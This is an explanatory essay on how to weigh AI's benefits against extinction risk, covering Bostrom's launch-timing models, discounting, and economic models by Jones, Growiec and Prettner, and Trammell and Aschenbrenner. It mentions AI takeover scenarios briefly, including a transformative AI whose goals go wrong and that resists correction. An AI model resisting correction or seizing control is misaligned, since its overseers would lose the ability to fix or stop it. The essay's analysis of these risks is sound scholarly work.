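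A rough count of deaths can favor either speed or delay, depending on how much extinction risk the delay removes. About 170,000 people die every day, according to a passage from Bostrom that Häggström quotes, or 62 million a year. In a population of 8 billion, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay therefore saves lives in expectation if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points, even on the generous assumption that AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived. Somebody who shares Barnett's concern for the living but thinks a year's delay would remove two points of risk should want to wait.

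Barnett's support for acceleration therefore also depends on estimates of risk. He thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would not make it much safer. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and corrected what went wrong, and he expects the same of AI. He also favours letting people innovate by default, because innovation has lifted billions out of poverty and enforcing caution requires coercion.

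In the comments on Barnett's post, Charlie Guthmann objected that one can't claim not to know the harms while treating the benefits as guaranteed. Guthmann estimated that even if AI could invent drugs instantly, approving them would take at least about seven years, so a sufficiently capable system in 2030 would have little effect on the drugs people take until the early 2040s. Guthmann also thought that some long-range predictions are possible. Someone who studied chimpanzees five million years ago and knew that humans were coming might have guessed that humans would dominate and chimpanzees would decline.

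Extinction is one of the few events whose effects we can expect to last, because nobody would be left to reverse them. This weakens the comparison with housing policy, where later governments can undo mistakes.

The claim that AI would replace humanity is open to several objections. Another commenter, Toby Tremlett, pointed out that AI might help somebody make a biological weapon before AI systems can keep running without humans. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would stop and the AI systems would fail too. AI successors might also not be conscious. Even a 10 percent chance that they would feel nothing implies an expected loss a tenth the size of the one Bostrom describes, which is still astronomical.

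The most direct objection in the comments on Barnett's post came from David Denkenberger, who argued that a universe run by AI would almost certainly be either better or worse than one run by humans, and that even a slight difference is enormous at this scale. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone it, so the benefit would be an extra period of human control that is brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger replied that this argument holds only if humans are certain to lose control eventually. If the chance is 99 percent, he argued, the remaining 1 percent still involves astronomical stakes.

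Denkenberger is right that "very likely" isn't enough for Barnett's purposes, but large stakes don't show that delay improves the odds. Slower progress might give researchers time to make AI safe, or it might let a worse government build it first. If we can't tell which effect is larger, we don't know whether multiplying by 10^23 gives a huge benefit or a huge harm. People who favour delay on the impersonal view need some reason to think it helps on balance, even if only very slightly.

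### Discounting the future

Economists usually discount future benefits, giving them less weight the later they come. Some of their reasons apply to money but not to well-being itself. A dollar received in 2126 is worth less than one received today because people can invest today's dollar and because the recipient in 2126 will probably be richer. The chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy a benefit is a reason to discount well-being too, unless the calculation already includes extinction risk.

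That leaves pure time preference, which means giving a happy year less weight simply because it comes later. Like most moral philosophers, Ord rejects it, arguing that people matter equally whenever they live. Economists are divided. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts. Their most common answer for the rate of pure time preference was zero, the median was 0.5 percent a year and the mean was 1.1 percent, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). More than three-quarters found an overall discount rate of 2 percent acceptable, but that rate also allows for future people being richer.

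Discounting the future at even 0.5 percent a year drastically changes Bostrom's comparison. If each future year is equally good, an endless future discounted at that rate has the same weight as 200 undiscounted years. Bostrom assumes that nearly all the value comes after the new technology arrives, and that humanity will probably survive to see it. Under those assumptions, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about two years, instead of more than 10 million years without discounting. At 1.1 percent, it is worth a delay of about eleven months.

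Bostrom correctly wrote that delay would lose an enormous amount of value even with some discounting. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a civilisation with 10^13 times today's population 3,000 years from now would still count as much as today's. But discounting also makes the loss from waiting a much larger share of the total value, so the case for a long delay can disappear even if the stakes remain astronomical.

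Discounting can also reverse the result in the table above. Suppose the plateau lasts a million years and progress brings the end forward by one year. The three early improvements of 10 count almost in full, while the lost year, worth 40, is so distant that it counts for almost nothing. The net loss of 10 becomes a gain of nearly 30. Forethought's essay describes this as robbing tomorrow to pay for today, and as a troubling basis for supporting progress.

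Barnett sets distant effects aside because he thinks nobody can predict them, so his argument doesn't need a discount rate. Evidence that delay reliably lowers the risk of extinction would therefore count against his argument. The same evidence would matter much less to someone who cares little about the distant future.

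## Calculating how long it is worth waiting

Suppose superintelligence could end ageing but might kill everyone, and researchers could make it safer with more time. People would keep dying in the meantime. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom calculates how long people alive today should want to wait before launch, which he defines as putting a superintelligent system into full use on a particular date. He accepts that a real launch would probably be gradual, but thinks the same trade-off would remain.

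### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

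If launching has a chance *x* of failure, life expectancy is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years with a launch and 40 years if there is never one. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The limit is so high because 1,400 years is so long. If superintelligence added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or a third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be two thirds.

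The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatments. One commenter on Bostrom's paper imagined that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got them. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and a risk of about one in 80,000 would cancel the gain.

Another commenter noticed a footnote in which Bostrom defines *x* as the expected share of the population that dies. Under that definition, killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years scores the same as a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. The commenter thought almost anybody would reject the first option. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find the second even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants.

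Bostrom replied that the model covers only life expectancy, and that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. The model leaves out how unequally people would share the extra years. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. He had included the 97 percent figure because some opponents of AI claimed or implied that much smaller risks would shorten our lives.

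### When waiting makes the launch safer

Binder's 2021 model deals with the more realistic choice of when to launch. A simplified version has three quantities. The background hazard *m* is the yearly chance of losing everything while waiting, *p* is the chance that a launch fails, and *r* is the rate at which safety research shrinks *p*. If the risk starts at *p*₀, after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Assume for now that only a successful launch has any value. The chance of getting one is

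e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch then succeeds.

Waiting slightly longer reduces the launch risk at a rate of *rp*. It also exposes us to the background hazard, but dying while waiting costs something only if the launch would have succeeded, so this loss accumulates at a rate of *m*(1 − *p*). Waiting is worthwhile as long as *rp* is larger than *m*(1 − *p*), which means as long as

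*p* > *m* / (*r* + *m*).

The rule is to wait until the risk falls to *m*/(*r* + *m*) and then launch, or to launch at once if the risk is already lower.

This example uses a starting risk of 20 percent and an *r* of 0.2 a year, so the risk falls by about 18 percent each year. The right value of *m* depends on whose interests count. For a living person with 40 years left on average, *m* is ordinary mortality, 1/40 or 0.025 a year. For someone who cares only whether humanity survives, *m* is the chance that something else wipes us out first, say 0.001 a year.

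| | Ordinary mortality (*m* = 0.025) | Background risk of extinction (*m* = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch when the risk reaches | 11.1% | 0.5% |
| Best wait | 2.9 years | 18.5 years |
| Chance of a successful launch now | 80% | 80% |
| Chance after the best wait | 82.6% | 97.7% |

If the world waits 18.5 years, the living person's chance of reaching a successful launch falls to 63 percent. If it waits only 2.9 years, humanity's chance is 89 percent instead of nearly 98.

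For the living person, though, being a few years late lowers their chance only slightly. It is 81.8 percent after five years, and it stays above the 80 percent they would get from an immediate launch until almost seven years have passed.

One commenter worried that anyone who repeated the calculation each year would always get the same answer and never launch. This doesn't happen as long as safety research keeps reducing the risk, because the rule sets the level of risk at which to launch, not a date. After a year of waiting, the risk in the example is 16.4 percent and the remaining wait is 1.9 years.

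With a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year and a launch risk that falls by 10 percent a year, humanity should launch at a risk of about 1 percent. Binder was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that people who feared for their own survival would accept higher risks. A government that put its chance of destruction in a war at 1 percent a year would launch at 9 percent. Better safety research could then backfire. If a new technique cut the risk from 15 percent to 8 percent during an international crisis, the government might launch immediately, whereas without the technique it might have waited for the crisis to pass and then for the risk to fall much further.

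### What the simple rule leaves out

The simple rule gives no value to the years before a launch. Bostrom counts them, along with the small risk of dying that remains afterwards. If *m*₀ is mortality before the launch and *m*₁ is mortality after it, the best time to launch is when the risk from launching reaches (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). In the example, this lengthens the wait only from 2.9 to 3.1 years, because 40 years is short compared with 1,400.

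The difference matters more in extreme cases. Under the simple rule, any gamble is worth taking in the end, because a constant background hazard will eventually kill us. In Bostrom's version, it is best never to launch if the risk is 99 percent and research can't reduce it, because a 1 percent chance of living 1,400 years is worth 14 years, and people can already expect to live another 40.

Both versions treat failure as death, but failure could be worse than death. A commenter on Bostrom's paper feared that the people who controlled the AI would keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. If failure were as bad as success is good, then under the simple rule the risk at which to launch would fall from 11.1 to 5.6 percent, and the wait would grow from 2.9 to 6.4 years.

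Both also assume that we know the risk, that safety research makes steady progress, and that somebody can choose the date for the whole world. Bostrom relaxes the first two assumptions in his later models. Rivals who refuse to wait make the third unrealistic.

### Why very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch

Bostrom calculated the best wait for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. The table shows some of these waits in years. The second column, which follows from his formula, shows how low the risk should be before a launch.

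| Fall in risk per year | Launch once risk is below | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | now | now | now | now | 16.9 |
| 1% | 69% | now | now | now | 14.3 | 31.4 |
| 10% | 19% | now | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 15.5 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

(The paper prints 14.3 where this table has 31.4. A commenter who recoded the model found the mistake.)

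If the starting risk is 50 percent, the worthwhile wait first gets longer and then shorter as safety progress speeds up, and it is longest when research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. If research cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, a year's delay lowers it by half a percentage point, from 50 to 49.5. About 2.5 percent of people die in that year, and half of them would have survived a launch, so on average the delay loses more lives than it saves. If research cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, the risk falls from 50 percent to 5 in the first year, and before the second year is over there is little left to gain by waiting.

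People who call for a long pause often do so because they expect safety research to be slow. Very slow research is a reason to launch sooner if only the lifespans of the living count, but a reason to wait much longer if only humanity's survival matters. In the survival case, with the same 50 percent starting risk, progress of 1 percent a year and a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, the simple rule gives a wait of about 170 years.

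### Discounting, better lives and reluctance to gamble

Bostrom calculated these waits by counting a year of life in the 2700s as equal to a year now. He also tries discounting future years at 3 percent a year. The expected 1,400 years after a successful launch are then worth about 33 present years, and the 40 years people have left without a launch are worth about 18. The limit in the launch-or-never model drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

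Discounting strengthens the case for delay here, because it reduces the value of the centuries a launch would add more than that of the earlier years people already expect. In Bostrom's 2003 argument about settling other galaxies, discounting weakened the case for delay. A rate of 3 percent is high for pure time preference, since the median in the survey by Drupp and colleagues was 0.5 percent. A lower rate would move the results back towards the table above.

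Superintelligence might also make life better, which favours an earlier launch. Take a starting risk of 50 percent, safety progress of 10 percent a year and the 3 percent discount rate. The best wait is 11.3 years if life after the launch is no better than life now, 6.7 years if it is twice as good, and 4.1 years if it is ten times as good. Further improvement makes little difference. Even for an infinitely good life, it would be best to wait until the risk fell to 34 percent, because a short delay still makes people more likely to get that life. This limit is

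(*m*₀ + *ρ*) / (*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*),

where *ρ* is the discount rate. Without discounting it is the same as the simple rule, which is what we should expect, since that rule gives no weight to the years before the launch.

If life after the launch is good enough, discounting shortens the wait, because it makes people more impatient for the better years. When life becomes ten times as good, the wait in this example is 9.1 years without discounting and 4.1 years with it.

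Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by making each additional year worth somewhat less than the one before, using a typical estimate from health economics. If life after the launch is twice as good, this adjustment lengthens the best wait for people alive today from 6.7 to 8.4 years. The launch would still have a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

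### Hurrying first and pausing later

Safety research will probably advance unevenly. Until a superintelligent system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones. Once it exists, they can examine it directly, test it in isolation and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress at that point, followed by a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until then. Afterwards, research cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70 percent for almost four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. The best plan is to pause for about nine months before launching if the starting risk is 20 percent, and for 1.3 years if it is 50 percent.

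Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten the five years as well. With a starting risk of 20 percent, it is best to skip them entirely, build the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launch, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch is then about 10.5 percent, compared with about 9.4 percent if the world takes the five years and then pauses for nine months. Skipping the five years adds about one percentage point of risk but brings the launch forward by four and a half years, in which more than 10 percent of the people alive would otherwise die.

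Someone who counts only extinction would make the opposite choice and wait. At 0.1 percent a year, the background risk over four and a half years is less than half a percentage point, which is smaller than the risk that hurrying adds.

Hurrying might also increase the starting risk, for example if developers took less care, but the model doesn't account for that. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) identifies another drawback of leaving safety research until late. Stronger models can make the research more productive, but it then comes too late to protect against earlier dangers.

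Most of the pauses in these scenarios last about four months or 1.3 years, the points at which Bostrom assumed that progress would slow. The model gives a good reason to pause while research is unusually productive, but we can't use it to predict how long that period will last, because nobody has yet done safety research on a superintelligent system.

A pause also gives researchers time to find out how dangerous the system is. In another model, Bostrom assumes the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time they cut the risk by a fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time, so the tests are much better at identifying extremely dangerous systems than at telling fairly dangerous ones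 apart.

In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In a scenario where the system already exists and research stays productive for longer, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk. The tests help in both cases because developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

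The case for pausing late is only about timing. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and says his models alone don't support any particular policy.

### Age, and cures that don't need superintelligence

The 40 years of remaining life is an average, and the best launch date varies widely from person to person. Under the simple rule, somebody with ten years left should accept any risk below 33 percent, so they would launch at once in the earlier example. Somebody with sixty years left should wait almost five years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best date earlier.

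A person might object that seventy years is a full life and that further years add little. If so, the young have much more to lose than the old, and the best date is later. Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful superintelligence would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

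The calculation depends even more on whether people could live much longer without superintelligence. If medicine developed without it cut mortality by 90 percent, the best wait in the earlier example would grow from 2.9 to about 14 years. Bostrom models an even larger fall, in which, as soon as the system exists, mortality drops to the level he expects after a successful launch. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 80 percent, the best pause then grows from 2.2 to 7.4 years. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3, it is 22 years.

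DaystarEld, a forum user, objected that Bostrom shows how much such a breakthrough would matter but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom models the speed of safety research in great detail, but his main tables in effect assume no chance of major life extension by other means. DaystarEld thought the analysis therefore fits a person over 60 with cancer and no family better than it fits everybody alive today.

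Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but gave no probability. He said that progress has been slow so far and that expensive treatments would take time to reach most of the world. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity medicine, another reason to pause late. He thought that even the person-affecting view would favour much slower and more cautious development if people became safe individually and collectively.

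The objection is strong for young people, who could benefit from a breakthrough in the 2050s, but weaker for people in their eighties, who would probably not live to see it.

### Leaving out future people

The most common complaint in the comments was that Bostrom counts only people alive now. The forum user habryka argued that this assumption determines the answer, because if only the present generation matters, and only AI can save it from death, then of course it should take enormous risks. By the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Habryka added that governments do plan for people not yet born, for example when they store nuclear waste.

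Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, as philosophers often do, and that he had explored the impersonal view in earlier papers. He also thought governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. Many governments pay for today's spending by leaving large debts to later generations.

Even partly adopting the impersonal view can change the answer. The commenter who recoded the model asked what would happen if people gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the launch moves from 8 months away to 11 years away. Expected remaining life falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

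This result is important because it holds even for people who are not very altruistic. People who would make that sacrifice should reject most of the immediate launches in Bostrom's tables, even if they care far more about themselves and their families than about anyone born later.

### Häggström's criticism

Besides objecting to the omission of future people, Häggström argues that Bostrom, by saying he is only exploring the person-affecting view, can present a striking case for speed and then disown it when challenged. Häggström thinks Bostrom is also responsible for what he chose to publish first. The paper leaves the impersonal analysis for later, and Häggström points out that a disaster might come before Bostrom completes it.

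Another reader, Jan Kulveit, made a similar complaint. He expected people to quote the paper as general support for acceleration. Bostrom accepted that this was plausible, and said it was also true of much of his other work.

Häggström is particularly troubled that the paper recommends an immediate launch in some cases where the risk is 95 percent. In Bostrom's tables, this happens only if safety research makes no progress at all and nobody discounts the future. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the best choice in that case is never to launch, unless life afterwards is much better. The 95 percent figure is therefore a poor summary of the paper. The recommendations to launch at 20 percent risk are harder to dismiss, because they hold under most of Bostrom's changes to the model.

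Häggström's more fundamental criticism is of how the paper treats preferences. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of extinction in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't name even 1 percent. An advocate of Bostrom's method could answer that these people are confused about what is good for them. Häggström calls that paternalism, and rejects it when it would mean accepting a large chance of killing everyone.

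Bostrom thinks the effects of people's concern for one another roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents. But a wish for humanity to continue has no opposing wish to offset it.

Kulveit, like Häggström, called for consent. Using the surgery analogy, he argued that a surgeon asks the patient before operating, but here a social planner would choose the date. Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision still needs to know the risks and benefits, and that a calculation can inform a choice without settling who should make it. He also expected the actual decision to come from a process that was neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thought it was worth asking in which direction people should try to influence it.

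## Weighing economic growth against the risk of catastrophe

Bostrom's calculations start from the years of life that people could gain, while economists usually start from income. They ask how long the world should keep going with AI if it makes everyone richer each year but also brings some yearly chance of ending civilisation. They imagine a social planner who makes this decision to maximise total well-being. No real institution has such power, but the exercise shows which assumptions favour speed or restraint.

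### How much danger extra income is worth

The best-known version is the economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In its simplest model, the planner chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. To keep the mathematics easy, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever. He says the risk figures are completely made up. The growth figure is deliberately generous to AI, at five times the American average of the past 150 years.

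Jones compares the gain with the danger by measuring both in consumption. Typical American estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. A 1 percent chance of losing everything is then as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. The AI adds 10 percent, so the planner runs it. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the loss would be 12 percent and the planner would never start.

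As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the same 1 percent risk becomes more costly. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the loss then equals the gain. In general, let *v*(*c*) be the number of years' consumption that a year of life is worth when consumption is *c*, *g* the growth rate and *δ* the yearly risk. The planner stops when

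*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, *γ*. If *γ* is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. On Jones's scale, a year at today's average American consumption then scores 6, doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5, doubling it again raises it to 6.75, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7.

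| *γ* | Years of running the AI | Consumption rises by a factor of | Extinction risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Poorer people should be more willing to accept the risk. If *γ* is 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. That person would start the AI even at a 2 percent annual risk of catastrophe, because the expected loss would be 5 percent of consumption and the gain would be 10 percent.

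### What longer lives change

In a second model, the planner decides only whether to adopt AI at all. Adoption raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, but everybody may die at the start. Jones also tries an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite, and another in which it halves mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. These are the highest risks the planner would accept:

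| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth justifies little extra risk when *γ* is 2, because it can only raise the score from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that increase. If *γ* is exactly 1, infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this second result unappealing, which is a good reason to give more weight to the lower rows.

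Longer lives matter more than faster growth because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. A rough calculation accounts for most of the effect. The model discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and mortality adds another 1 percent. Halving mortality lowers the total from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which makes the future worth a third more. With that gain, the gamble breaks even at a 25 percent chance of losing everything, and faster growth raises the break-even chance slightly.

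Giving the distant future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk of catastrophe, depending on whether AI also extends lives. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, as in Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. This result depends on mortality staying at 1 percent forever without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve mortality a century later anyway, AI would only bring the longer lives forward by a century, and the case for accepting so high a risk would largely disappear.

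Jones also acknowledges that the model's planner can't wait while safety research lowers the risk, although waiting may be best. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to the model, and after its author corrected a coding error in 2025, pausing was best in some cases. Jones acknowledges too that the original model, like Bostrom's launch-or-never model, treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. People who think extinction is worse would therefore accept less risk than the tables suggest.

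### A planner who wants AI almost completely safe

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion. P(doom) is a popular name for the chance that AI causes extinction or permanently takes away humanity's power. They study transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect explosive growth only if such a system also takes over the main decisions in the economy, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold growth back.

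An AI takeover could lead to doom if the AI's goals are wrong from the start, or if they go wrong later and the system resists correction. Suppose each of the following has a 50 percent chance: transformative AI arrives, it then takes over, its goals are wrong from the start, and, if they are not, it later resists correction. The first route then has a probability of 12.5 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and the second has half that, so p(doom) is about 19 percent.

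Their planner compares a world growing at 1.75 percent a year without transformative AI to one growing at 30 percent with it. In the main case, the planner discounts future well-being by 3 percent a year and *γ* is 1.5, which they consider realistic. The planner builds the AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. If extinction is certain to come eventually, the planner builds the AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. If the danger keeps rising with consumption, the planner never builds it. The limit on immediate risk rises to 45 percent with logarithmic utility and falls to about 0.001 percent when *γ* is 2.

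Jones's planner accepts a risk of 4.9 percent when *γ* is 2, so risk aversion can't explain the whole difference. Most of it comes from the different values of a year of life in the two models. Growiec and Prettner assume that life has no value at a subsistence level of consumption. Their results fit a starting consumption about 47,000 times that level. This is close to an American's yearly consumption in dollars, so they appear to have set subsistence at one dollar a year. In their main case, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model.

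If a year of life is worth six years' consumption and everything else stays the same, the limit in the main case rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Growiec and Prettner report that leaders of AI companies have put p(doom) at about 10 to 25 percent. That whole range is far above the original limit, but its lower part is below the revised one, which changes the practical conclusion.

They think transformative AI could speed up growth somewhat without taking over, which would avoid the extinction risk of a takeover. Their comparison also omits this option. Including it would make the planner more cautious, because there would be less to gain from a takeover.

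Their case for spending more on safety is less sensitive to the value of life. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, and valuing a year of life at six years' consumption lowers this only to about 80 percent. These figures are less extreme than they look, because at 30 percent annual growth consumption rises eightfold in seven years, so giving up 87.5 percent sets the economy back by seven years. The result still depends on that growth continuing indefinitely. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) addresses the spending question separately.

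### When faster progress lowers the total risk

In these models, a planner who refuses AI faces no danger of extinction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that stagnation isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists. A world that stopped inventing things today would still face the risk of nuclear war every year. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may well be high.

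Their first reason is that faster progress shortens the time the world spends at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose the world must pass through two levels to reach a safe one, with an annual risk of catastrophe of 0.5 percent at the first and 2 percent at the second. If each level lasts ten years, the total risk is about 22 percent. If each lasts five, it is about 12 percent. The faster world is more dangerous in years six to ten because it has already reached the second level. People living then could easily conclude that faster progress had been a mistake, even though it had nearly halved the total risk.

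The second reason is that richer societies will pay more for safety. Aschenbrenner and Trammell explained in an earlier version of the paper that people who already have plenty lose little by giving up some consumption, and they have a better future to protect. The danger can therefore rise and then fall as societies grow richer, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. The rising value of life makes the planner in Jones's model stop the AI, but in this model it makes the planner spend more on protection, and faster growth brings that spending forward.

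Society may need an enormous amount of protection. In the latest version, as Growiec and Prettner describe it, the hazard rises as the economy grows and falls as society spends a larger fraction of its output on safety. Humanity survives indefinitely only if that fraction approaches 100 percent quickly enough. Consumption could still grow if output grew faster than the fraction left for it shrank, but no country has come close to running its economy this way in peacetime.

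Doing the same risky experiments sooner leaves step risk unchanged. But doing twice as many experiments a year may more than double the yearly danger, for example because people have less time to learn from one before starting the next. In that case, according to a passage of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases step risk. The best pace balances this increase against the reduction in state risk. It is finite, but above zero as long as there is any state risk.

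In a simple model, whether faster progress lowers the total risk depends on the relative sizes of state risk and step risk. Suppose state risk is inversely proportional to the pace of progress and step risk is directly proportional to it. If a passage to safety at today's pace carries 8 points of state risk and 2 of step risk, doubling the pace changes these to 4 and 4, so the total falls from 10 to 8. If it instead carries 2 points of state risk and 8 of step risk, doubling the pace raises the total from 10 to 17, while halving it lowers the total to 8.

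Growiec and Prettner think the danger from AI is several orders of magnitude larger than the dangers AI might remove. They put humanity's expected lifespan under natural risks at hundreds of thousands of years or more, and think nuclear and biological weapons shorten it by perhaps one or two orders of magnitude. If the resulting lifespan is 10,000 years, the risk from dangers other than AI is about 0.01 percent a year. Bringing AI forward by two years would then avoid only about 0.02 percentage points of risk, and an equally small increase in the danger from AI would cancel the benefit. The case for speed is stronger if the main danger is a long period in which people have dangerous AI systems but not yet the defences against them.

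The argument also depends on reasonably good policy. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that acceleration typically increases risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration itself adds to the danger. Both conditions could hold for frontier AI. A participant in an online discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that fear of conquest can lead countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Greater wealth would then let them spend more on the weapons as well as on safety.

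*Summary: High risk, low reward* reports another objection, from the philosopher David Thorstad, that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model ties risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The later versions partly answer this by considering the danger at each level of technology, but they still assume that people can buy safety by giving up consumption. That is plausible for vaccines and secure laboratories, but nobody yet knows how much money it would take to make a superintelligent system safe, or whether money would be enough.

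The result also concerns faster progress in all technologies together. In the two-year example, AI arrives sooner, but institutions and many protective technologies may not. A general speed-up brings the vaccine forward along with the pathogen, whereas a speed-up in AI might bring the pathogen forward by more than the vaccine. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, goes further than the result and suggests that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. It also notes that Aschenbrenner has warned elsewhere of extreme risks from racing through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

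### Learning about harm along the way

The planners discussed so far know the probability of disaster before they decide. In practice, people learn about a technology partly by using it and partly by waiting while researchers study it and slow side effects appear. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call these learning by doing and learning by waiting. Whether delay is useful depends greatly on which kind matters more.

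Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new technology is harmful. If it is safe, a year of full use brings a benefit of 10. If it is harmful, full use does 200 in irreversible damage. If waiting a year would reveal which is the case, waiting gives up an expected benefit of 9 but avoids an expected loss of 20, so it is better to wait. If people could undo three quarters of the damage, the expected loss would be only 5, and starting at once would be better.

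Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study learning by waiting in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). As Jones summarizes their result, it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and costs if the costs are partly irreversible. Joshua Gans studies learning by doing in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). If the harm can be discovered only through use, restricting use also limits the evidence, so a small trial may be best. In the example, a trial at a tenth of full scale would risk an expected loss of 2 and miss 8.1 of the first year's benefit. The total, 10.1, is about half the expected loss from using the technology fully at once.

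Koh and Sanguanmoo allow both kinds of learning, including the case where a side effect appears only after people have used a technology long enough. They also treat the company and the regulator separately. The company may know more about the technology, and it is more willing to take risks because it gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does. Nobody can reverse an expansion once the company has made it.

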